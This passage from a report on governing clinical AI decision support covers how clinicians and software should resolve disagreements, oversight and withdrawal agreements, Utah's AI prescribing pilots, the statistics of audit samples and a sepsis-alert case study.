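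If PE-TER had this kind of authority, Dr Parker would have a reason to set aside the patient's appearance and fears, which PE-TER can't assess. If Dr Parker had it, PE-TER's recommendation would not affect the decision, so there would be little point in running the software. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that neither should have it here. They accept that an AI's output can sometimes stand alone, as with images of diabetic eye disease, but regard such cases as exceptions.

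The argument is stronger against the AI's authority than against the clinician's. Guidance that gives Dr Parker the final say gives her decisional authority, and she can hold that authority while still treating PE-TER's output as evidence. Keren's definition rules out a doctor who treats her own first impression as a reason to stop looking.

### What the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues would rather begin with the source of the disagreement. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, since PE-TER may rely mainly on the scan. They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, for example if PE-TER treats an old bleed as a minor risk. Or they may differ over what matters, since both recommendations are cautious but one guards against another clot and the other against a bleed.

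A clinician and an AI can also recommend the same drug for different reasons, or accept the same scan and recommend different treatments. Pozzi and colleagues argue that in the second situation Dr Parker gains new duties to tell the patient about the clot that she and PE-TER both recognise, and to keep monitoring it.

They advise against any standard protocol for resolving disagreements, because the sources vary so much and both parties may be wrong, or right for different reasons. They are right that no protocol can supply the answer. But a resident alone at night still needs a standard way to start. A related editorial, *Computer Says* by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, suggests treating disagreement as a signal of uncertainty instead of error. It also proposes that software should flag when it lacks data about the patient or when the decision depends on the patient's own experience. (Jongsma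 also co-wrote the article on Dr Parker, so the editorial is not independent support.)

Even without such flags, a clinician can first ask whether the AI had the same information they did. If it did, they can ask whether the disagreement is about how likely each outcome is or how bad it would be. The question about information comes first because anyone can check what went into the software, but it may be impossible to find out how the software weighed it.

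| They differ over | Enough time to check | Little time, one option easy to reverse | Little time, no option easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact (same information, different reading) | Repeat or add a test, then ask a physician who has heard neither answer | Take the reversible option and set a time to recheck | Prefer whichever has the better local record on such cases; if there is none, the clinician's judgement stands |
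| Missing information | Find it, enter it and run the AI again | Take the reversible option while someone looks for it | Prefer the recommendation that takes the missing fact into account, usually the clinician's |
| Values | Ask the patient | Take the option that keeps the patient's choice open | Follow the patient's known wishes, or ask whoever speaks for them |

These rules are defaults that the responsible clinician can depart from. Before using them, a hospital should test them on a few of its own past disagreements. It also has to check that the law and the product's terms allow each rule.

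Dr Parker would first check whether PE-TER had the kidney results and the history of bleeding. If it didn't, she can enter them and run it again. If it did, an ultrasound scan of the legs could show whether more clots are likely to reach the lungs. Any remaining disagreement is probably about values, so she should ask the patient. Berz warns that patients can't reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and a machine when they aren't equipped to assess either, so Dr Parker should ask which outcome the patient fears more, a growing clot or another bleed, and not whose recommendation to trust. As long as someone is actually watching the patient, monitoring is the easier option to reverse while they decide, because she can start the drug within the hour.

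### Who has to justify a decision

In practice, clinicians usually have to explain their decision only when they depart from the AI's recommendation. Bjerring and Busch accept this arrangement, allowing that a doctor's experience may excuse a departure if the doctor makes the case for it. Kempt and Nagel think the burden of proof falls on the physician because the AI can't defend its recommendation. They argue that this makes moral responsibility for the decision hard to attribute, so they want a second physician to resolve the disagreement.

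Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Two parties can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. A physician who takes the AI's output as confirmation should therefore be able to explain why it counts as confirmation. Jongsma and Sand also object that if agreement and disagreement need the same justification, the rule of disagreement would require a second physician to review every case, and the AI would add work instead of saving it.

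Disagreement between a clinician and an AI may call for more scrutiny than agreement does. If they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is certainly wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that their answer is right, but it usually means an error is much less likely.

#### The freedom to deviate

A burden of proof is fair only if clinicians can depart from the AI when they have good reasons. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, defend that freedom without treating it as a privilege of the profession. While a patient may refuse treatment for any reason or none, a physician has this freedom only to serve the patient, because no general rule can fit every individual's circumstances and wishes. A physician therefore has no right to ignore an AI tool that helps patients, but has the right, and sometimes the duty, to reject a particular recommendation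 when there are arguments that it isn't best for this patient.

This argument depends on facts that may change. Funer and Wiesing accept that limiting physicians' discretion would be legitimate if something else served patients better. They think physicians still need that discretion because of the present limitations of AI tools. To exercise it, they say, physicians need enough information about the tool and its output, the competence to fit that output into a decision, and a workplace where they can deviate in justified cases without pressure.

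The last condition is partly outside a hospital's control. Doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In September 2026, California's governor vetoed AB 2575, a bill that addressed protection for clinicians who override decision support (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). A hospital can still control its own paperwork, and it should avoid requiring it only when clinicians disagree with the AI.

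#### When to ask for a reason

It makes more sense to tie the burden to the evidence and the possible harm. A clinician should give a reason for departing from the AI when both had the same information and the tool has a good local record, or when the departure leaves a dangerous condition untreated. A clinician should give a reason for following it in these situations:

- the action is hard to reverse;
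- the clinician knows something relevant that the AI doesn't;
- the AI recommends unusual care;
- the clinician first thought otherwise and then changed their mind.

In routine cases outside both groups, nobody needs to write anything. Where a reason is necessary, one line is enough, such as "Past gut bleed, patient fears another, small clot, recheck at 18:00". *MultiRetNet* proposes that clinicians who override a retinal grading tool choose a short code, such as poor image quality or a highlighted area in the wrong place. The same design sends cases to a more senior reviewer before any referral if the AI's confidence is low. Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, and a hospital could add a few for accepting an output, such as "checked against the original scan".

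### When both agree and are wrong

Suppose that PE-TER and Dr Parker both recommend the full dose for a patient who already takes an anticoagulant that another hospital prescribed. Dr Parker doesn't know about the prescription, and PE-TER has no record of it. Their agreement makes Dr Parker more confident, and no rule for disagreement applies, so the patient gets the full dose and bleeds. Rosenbacke and colleagues, whom Pozzi and colleagues cite, call this false confirmation.

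In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians planning treatment for seriously ill patients often became more confident when information from the AI fitted a plan they already had. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* warns that this kind of confirmation bias can be as dangerous as automation bias. However, clinicians sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis even when the AI agrees with it. In the ear study, they changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's output, and in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their original answer.

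Agreement between a clinician and an AI is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the clinician answers a yes-or-no question incorrectly in 15% of cases and the AI does so in 10%.

| In 1,000 cases | Errors unrelated | Errors often shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 810 |
| They disagree | 220 | 130 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1 in 52 | 1 in 15 |

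The agreements of the pair in the right-hand column are much less reliable, although the pair's higher agreement rate looks reassuring on a dashboard. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a second physician would see the 130 disagreements and none of the 60 shared errors. Some shared errors are likely in practice, because difficult cases are difficult for everyone. In the dermatology study of the CORA assistant, physicians' first answers were wrong in 29% of all cases, but in 48% of the cases where CORA was wrong.

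Having a second physician review every case where the clinician and the AI agree would be too expensive, but two cheaper measures can catch some of the mistakes they share. Before any action that is hard to reverse, someone can check one fact that neither the clinician nor the AI has confirmed. In this case, a nurse could ask the patient or a relative which tablets the patient takes. The hospital can also give a random sample of agreed cases to a physician who sees neither answer. If errors are shared as in the table, 50 such cases would contain three or four mistakes on average. Sampling protects very few patients directly, but it can reveal the kinds of mistakes that clinicians and the software both make.

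## Writing the agreement, widening it in stages and withdrawing it

A hospital can find mistakes shared by clinicians and the software by sampling cases where they agreed, but only if someone has the job of reviewing the sample and the power to act on it. Before launch, the hospital therefore has to write down who does what, what evidence would justify a wider role for the software, and what would end the software's permission.

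### What the agreement contains

Liu and Liu call the central document an automation scope of practice. A nurse's scope of practice is what their licence and training allow them to do. The automation version lists what the software may do and under what conditions, with a separate entry for each pair of task and action.

Pan and colleagues describe how a hospital can arrive at an entry. The hospital divides the workflow into small tasks and gives each a provisional tier, based on how risky and urgent the task is, how much it depends on a physician's knowledge of the context, and how easily someone can verify the output. It then applies stricter review if an error would be severe or irreversible, if the evidence conflicts, or if some groups of patients could fare worse. Finally, it decides who may act on the output, who supervises them, and when a second person must check it. Their tier 0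 means work that physicians should not delegate, so it differs from Liu and Liu's A0.

The extract below is an invented entry for the kidney model. This hospital has dropped the automatic pause on gentamicin and instead lets the software prepare a pause for a doctor to release (A2).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Prepare a pause on the next gentamicin dose when predicted risk passes the threshold |
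| Software | Version 3.2, with the threshold the committee approved in March |
| Patients | Adults in cardiac intensive care, up to seven days after surgery |
| Not permitted | Patients on dialysis or with an infected heart valve; any change to a dose or to another drug |
| Reviewer | The intensive care resident on the rota; the consultant if the resident doesn't answer within five minutes |
| When | Before the pause takes effect |
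| What the reviewer sees | The last three kidney results with their times, urine output, gentamicin level, the infection specialist's advice and the tool's local false-alarm rate |
| If nobody answers | The dose stays as prescribed, and the nurse can query it as usual |
| Override | The resident rejects the pause with one code |
| Suspension | The charge nurse can stop the tool at any hour by phone; only the committee can restart it |
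| Fallback | Urine output and daily blood tests |
| Records | The output, the reviewer's screen, the decision and the times |
| End | Twelve months after signing, unless the committee renews it, or earlier if a listed trigger occurs |

The row on unanswered pages is easy to leave out, but it decides whether the entry is really A2, because silence isn't authorisation.

A single nurse can stop the tool at any hour, because an unnecessary stop does little harm on a ward that can fall back on blood tests. Restarting it requires a committee, because someone first has to find out why the nurse stopped it.

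### The case for the permission

Liu and Liu's other document, the autonomy safety case, links the software's authority to evidence from this deployment and states the remaining risks. Safety cases are common in engineering. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, describes one as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. Writing the argument down helps expose unstated assumptions.

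Suppose that after six months the hospital considers letting the software pause gentamicin by itself (A3). Part of the safety case might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Claim the hospital would need | Evidence from six months at A2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most pauses would be right | Residents rejected 240 of 600 prepared pauses, and a specialist agreed with 45 of 50 sampled rejections | Too weak |
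| Someone would notice a wrong pause quickly | In ten night drills, nurses noticed eight pauses within 15 minutes and two after more than an hour | Partly supported |
| Staff could reverse it in time | Nurses can lift a pause in one step | Supported |
| The software would leave excluded patients alone | The diagnosis code for an infected valve was missing in 3 of 40 cases | Not supported |

The committee should leave this entry at A2. A safety case that can only end in approval is of little use.

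Evidence from elsewhere seldom fills such gaps. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an examination of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list. Public summaries reported clinical performance studies for 505 of them, of which 41 were prospective and 12 randomised. US hospitals may also get less information from their records vendors. From 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic, a federal rule no longer requires certified record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs. A hospital that wants those details will have to require them in the purchase contract.

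For agents that manage a patient over days or weeks, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes a safety case that also covers changes in the patient, because these can make unchanged software unsuitable. In the kidney example, a patient who develops an infected heart valve on the fifth day after surgery falls outside the scope that afternoon. The agreement therefore needs rules for ending the permission for one patient as well as for the whole ward, and for handing over any unfinished action to a named person.

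### Who watches what

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that someone has to assign oversight, train people for it and fit it into the organisation, because it doesn't arise by itself. They distinguish at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs, systemic oversight uses pooled data to improve the system or the work around it, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their radiology example, a senior radiologist audits decisions while clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in the software's performance.

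A hospital could divide the layers as follows.

| Who | Watches | Can do alone | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The output for this patient | Reject it or stop the tool on the ward | Rejection codes and near misses |
| Safety officer | Results by ward, shift and patient group; unanswered pages; a sample of accepted outputs | Return an action to a stricter level of review | Patterns to the committee, explanations to the wards |
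| Governance committee | Whether the evidence, the law, the product's terms and complaints still support the permission | Renew, narrow or withdraw it | Decisions and reasons to staff, the vendor and patient representatives |

Suppose six residents each reject two pauses in a month because the software has used an old blood result. Each resident puts the two cases down to bad luck, but the safety officer sees twelve rejections with the same code, ten of them from one ward. The cause is a delay in sending that ward's results to the record. The safety officer suspends prepared pauses on that ward the same day and tells the committee, which asks whether other tools use the same results. The residents also need to hear what happened, or they may conclude that nobody reads the codes and stop choosing them carefully.

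Information also has to reach clinicians. A vendor's notice of an update usually goes to an office, and a resident who doesn't hear about it can't watch for new kinds of error. Gaube and colleagues propose a framework but don't report a trial of it, so it helps a hospital find gaps but doesn't establish that three layers prevent more harm than two.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's prescribing pilots are a useful example of a permission meant to loosen in stages, because the state publishes its agreements. Its AI office can adjust or set aside a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. National Law Review lists earlier agreements for a teenage mental health app and a dental diagnosis tool. By October 2026, Utah had prescribing pilots with Doctronic, Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health, and the health systems Intermountain and University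 of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

#### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Patients confirm their identity and answer questions about their medicines and history, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The chatbot can renew about 190 drugs, but not controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

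Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state waives only the rules in an attached schedule, and Doctronic may not use the waiver for anything outside its written proposal. Before handling a request, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. Its monthly reports must give the numbers of approved and refused requests, and how often physicians agreed with each type of decision. Patients keep every legal remedy, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

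Utah's AI office says its agreements cover only state rules. State and federal law both reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends partly on federal regulators continuing not to intervene.

Doctronic's agreement dates from October 2025. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Where the software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as none, minor or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried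 to defeat the safeguards found potential weaknesses, although the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

These results are reassuring but limited. They come from two monthly reports, made while physicians were still authorising every request, and the update does not give the number of renewals. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to ABC News. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December, so the state has presumably extended it beyond its first year.

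#### The medical board's objection

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it was live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, they said, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026) made a similar objection in May, adding that laboratory tests may be overdue.

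The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, a physician was approving every renewal, and the software had to ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness. They invited the board to examine the data as it came in.

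The reply is a good answer for the first phase but a weaker one for later phases, in which the renewal goes out before a physician sees it. The board was objecting to that prospect. The board's comparison also needs care, because ordinary renewals often fall short of the assessment it describes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued on 6 May, that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with limited review, and that Utah pharmacists may already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some patients may otherwise go without their medicine.

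But the office also accepts that a patient's history matters most in long-term disease. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a falling kidney result or a new pregnancy. The office considered requiring either access to the patient's health record or a telehealth visit, but rejected this because it would shut out many of the people the pilot might help. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to accept one or the other and record the reason when they decline.

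#### How the state tightened the terms

The same memo proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, would answer questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before every refill, and any "yes" would go to a physician. They would also see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.

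The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Those terms could have undermined the remedies that the agreement was supposed to preserve for patients. A hospital should therefore read the vendor's terms for patients as well as its own contract with the vendor.

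The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative, from the list, and says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office now requires 250 in each group of drugs, as well as the state's approval. The medical board has set up a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. The board did not get the suspension it sought, but the pilot became stricter after board members and others complained.

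#### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla's pilot goes further, because its software assesses a new complaint and starts treatment. The office limits it to mild and moderate acne in adults and to low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The software must have hard stops, which automatically block or escalate requests from patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

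| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A physician approves every renewal | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| To move on | 250 prescriptions in the drug group, agreed benchmarks and state approval | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops across "hundreds of cases" |
| Second stage | A physician reviews each renewal soon after it goes out | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the fact |
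| Third stage | Physicians check a random sample, about 10% according to Dinsmore | Monthly audit of at least 10%, plus every adverse event and disagreement |

Bruce, reporting on the launch in Becker's Hospital Review, put Nolla's steps at the 100th and 500th patient and described the final sample as weekly. The signed agreement is the place to check such details. Regulators must be told of a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to full physician review. The pilot began only in October 2026, too recently to provide much evidence on safety.

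Under Utah's draft law, software that acts before a clinician reviews the case could operate only under one of these sandbox agreements, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients could sue whoever controls the software as a health care provider, including anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable it. Read literally, that might cover a hospital that lets its charge nurse turn the software off, which would discourage hospitals from allowing it. The state is still asking for comments on the draft.

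### What a clean run of cases proves

Stages like these depend on a count of reviewed cases, which can put an upper limit on the software's failure rate. If the software fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures in *n* cases. This bound is close to 3/*n* for all but very small *n*.

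| Cases reviewed, no failures | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A single failure in 500 cases raises the bound to about 0.9%, and two raise it to about 1.3%.

The rule shows why Utah's change to Doctronic's test matters. If patients used ten groups of drugs equally, 250 prescriptions in total would include only 25 from each group. Twenty-five prescriptions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% in that group, compared with 1.2% after 250.

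The hospital also has to count the right cases. If the software should have blocked only 20 of 500 acne patients, "no missed hard stops" means that it blocked all 20, and it could still be missing up to 14% of such patients. A hospital can test this better by adding invented patients who should trigger each hard stop.

Agreement rates can mislead similarly. If physicians would refuse 4% of renewals, software that approved everything would agree with them 96% of the time and pass a test requiring 95% agreement without stopping any unsafe renewals. Doctronic must report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, which is more informative than one overall percentage.

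#### What the count misses

A few hundred reviews can easily miss rare, severe harm. If one renewal in 5,000 led to a serious bleed, 500 cases would have a 90% chance of including none, but a service with 50,000 renewals a year would cause about ten. Ruling out that rate would take 15,000 cases without a serious bleed, each followed up for long enough for bleeding to occur. For such risks, removing a dangerous drug from the list is likely to protect patients sooner than waiting for more cases.

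The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the failure rate after 500 apparently clean cases could be as high as 1.2%, instead of 0.6%. Nolla's second physician should help, though less if both physicians find the same cases difficult. The hospital can take the detection rate for this calculation from its own test of how many errors its reviewers catch.

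A clean run can also be luck. Software that fails in 1% of cases has an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure. If ten drug groups each had that failure rate, there would be a 57% chance that at least one passed. Restarting the count after every failure creates the same problem, since a company that keeps trying will eventually get a clean run. The agreement should specify what has to change after a failure before a new count begins, and the committee should see the earlier attempts.

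Finally, the bound applies only to the software and patients that the reviewers saw. An update or a new group of patients may invalidate it. The Utah office notes that nobody knows how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients.

Sampling after the first stages is slow to find such changes. Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians audit 10%, and one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong. About 12 patients a year would receive a seriously wrong prescription, and a year's audit would have roughly a 30% chance of including none of those prescriptions. Audits work better if they include more of the riskiest cases, and if pharmacists and patients can easily report errors the audits miss.

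### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals may not keep up such checks. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

Yesil's short article doesn't identify the review, and its headline overstates the finding. Teams may monitor a tool without writing about it, and 12 studies is a small sample. Still, if formal monitoring were normal in these projects, at least one of the 12 would probably have mentioned it.

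One plausible reason is that a project has a budget and a launch date, while monitoring has neither. An agreement can correct this by naming someone responsible for monitoring and setting aside hours for it. Reading 50 sampled cases a month at four minutes each takes a little over three hours, and following up the problems will take longer. A hospital that can't find those hours shouldn't move an action from A2 to A3, because A3 relies on this monitoring.

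### When to tighten or withdraw

In their paper on public authorisation, Liu and Liu call for a review when complaints rise, overrides recur, trust falls or concerns about a group of patients persist. They also want an automatic review whenever the model, vendor, data, patients, purpose, workflow or degree of autonomy changes materially. For the kidney model, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Immediate change | Who can order it |
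|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to which the software may have contributed | Suspend the action on every ward | Any consultant or charge nurse |
| The software acts on an excluded patient | Suspend the action until someone finds the cause | Safety officer |
| New version, data source or patient group | Show the risk only, until the hospital repeats its tests | Safety officer |
| More than 1 in 20 pages unanswered in a week | Show the risk only, until staffing improves | Safety officer |
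| Errors or complaints concentrated in one group | Check every output for that group | Safety officer |
| Rejections suddenly double or almost disappear | Audit 50 cases within a week | Safety officer |
| No measurable benefit by the renewal date | Let the permission lapse | Committee |

The thresholds are only examples. A hospital should choose its own before launch, because a team that has spent a year on a tool will find it hard to agree that the results are bad enough to stop using it.

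Liu and Liu add that a named person outside the deploying team must be able to trigger a review. In Utah, for example, the medical board had only an advisory role, so the offices that had signed Doctronic's agreement also decided whether to suspend it. Their decision may have been right, but the board would have found a review by someone else easier to accept. In a hospital, the outsider could be a patient representative or a senior clinician from another department. For most tools, the power to force a review within, say, two weeks is enough, and it doesn't let one opponent block a useful tool indefinitely. For uses with serious consequences that patients can't avoid, Liu and Liu would also delegate a power to pause the deployment. These proposals still need evaluation.

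Tightening oversight can harm patients too. If the rural eye clinic sends all 600 photographs back to an ophthalmologist who has time for 160, most patients will have to wait. An agreement that provides for a return to full review therefore has to name the reviewers, or state that the service would shrink and which patients would come first.

On the day of withdrawal, staff need to know what replaces the software and whether anyone still has the skill to do the work unaided. Someone also has to preserve the logs, cancel actions that haven't yet taken effect, and check past cases for patients the fault may have harmed. Utah requires Doctronic to submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end, covering harm to users, legal action and complaints. For the kidney model, the pharmacist should first find every pause still in force, because some of those patients may need their next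 dose within the hour.

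## A worked case: one sepsis alert in two hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals use the same sepsis alert, but they don't all have the same staff to respond to it at night. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) reports that it kills over ten million people a year and that no laboratory test reliably identifies it. Sepsis can kill within hours, according to Scientific American, and prompt antibiotics and fluids are associated with lower mortality, so a flag can't wait for the next ward round, as the kidney model's could. But treating everyone who might have sepsis means giving many people antibiotics they don't need.

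### What evaluations of the alert found

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each health system, they chose the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

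| Health system | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis, per ten | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 1.3 | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 2.6 | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 2.5 | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 2.0 | 4.2 hours |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more than 40% of its sepsis cases, so each hospital has to set its own. The model's version also matters, because at the same sensitivity the original was right about only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

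Even version 2 probably misses more than 40% of cases. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, and these made up 10–30% of sepsis cases. They also identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody suspected doesn't count as a miss.

The false-alarm figures are much higher if every high score counts as an alert. Staff would then deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals around Boston, with 6 false alarms for each correct one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by individual prediction.

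Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for a few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the predictions became barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones. Epic's software was not tuned to these hospitals' patients, so a tuned version might do better. Still, it seems safer to silence the alert only after someone has examined the patient, and to end the silence if the score clearly rises.

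Neither study measured whether patients did better. Other research suggests that this depends heavily on who responds. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* covers a randomised rollout in which a visible warning of septic shock barely changed the share of patients who got early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). In another study in the same review, an alert for deteriorating patients prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the case, and was associated with a 10.4-point drop in the share of patients whose care had to be escalated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

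The evidence on deaths is weaker. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after two San Diego emergency departments introduced an alert called COMPOSER, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

### Two invented hospitals

Hospital A and Hospital B both install version 2 on their wards. The hospitals and all figures about them are invented, although the 60% sensitivity and the two true cases per ten flagged patients fit Wong and colleagues' results.

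| One 12-hour night (invented) | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Beds | 500 | 250 |
| Patients flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 2 | 1 |
| Sepsis cases the software misses | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Who can respond | Two rapid-response nurses, with 240 free minutes between them | One doctor for all the wards, with 60 free minutes |
| Time to assess one patient | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |

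Rapid-response nurses are experienced nurses who go to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. Over 30 nights, the software would miss about 40 of Hospital A's 100 sepsis cases and 20 of Hospital B's 50. Both hospitals therefore need a rule for patients who look ill but have no alert.

### What the alert can set off

The tasks and actions are the same in both hospitals. A flag can lead to blood tests, antibiotics or intravenous fluids. An unnecessary blood test wakes the patient and hurts a little. An unnecessary antibiotic can cause an allergic reaction and encourages resistant bacteria. Unnecessary fluids can be dangerous within hours for someone whose kidneys or heart can't cope with them.

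Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes such a case in Nevada. A sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure. Hospitals A and B both decide that no alert will trigger fluids and that a doctor must order them separately.

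### Who has authority now, on paper and in practice

Hospital A's written rules make clear who has authority. A rapid-response nurse may examine any patient and start blood tests under a standing order, which is a doctor's advance permission to act for any patient who meets set criteria. The ward doctor prescribes, and a critical care consultant is in the building all night.

Duke University Hospital had a similarly clear plan when it launched its alert, Sepsis Watch, in the emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports that the software identified about 21 patients on an average day who had sepsis or were at high risk of it. A rapid-response nurse reviewed each patient's chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, who had to confirm the diagnosis before treatment.

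The plan specified who should call whom, but the nurses still had to persuade doctors who outranked them. The nurses worked elsewhere in the hospital, hadn't seen the patients and often didn't know the doctors. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Hao reports that one nurse recalled thinking "Are you kidding me?"

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven doctors. The nurses had developed their own tactics for calling doctors. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, or mentioned a detail from the chart to show they had read it. They avoided calling just before shift changes and often saved up several patients for one call. One nurse said of doctors who weren't worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them." Some doctors told nurses they feared a lawsuit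 if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

*Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's ethnographic study of the project, calls this "repair work" and argues that it is often hidden and undervalued. Royer (2020), in a summary with the same title, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in doctors' minds, rather than because of the software's alerts. If so, a hospital that bought similar software without nurses to make the calls might get little benefit.

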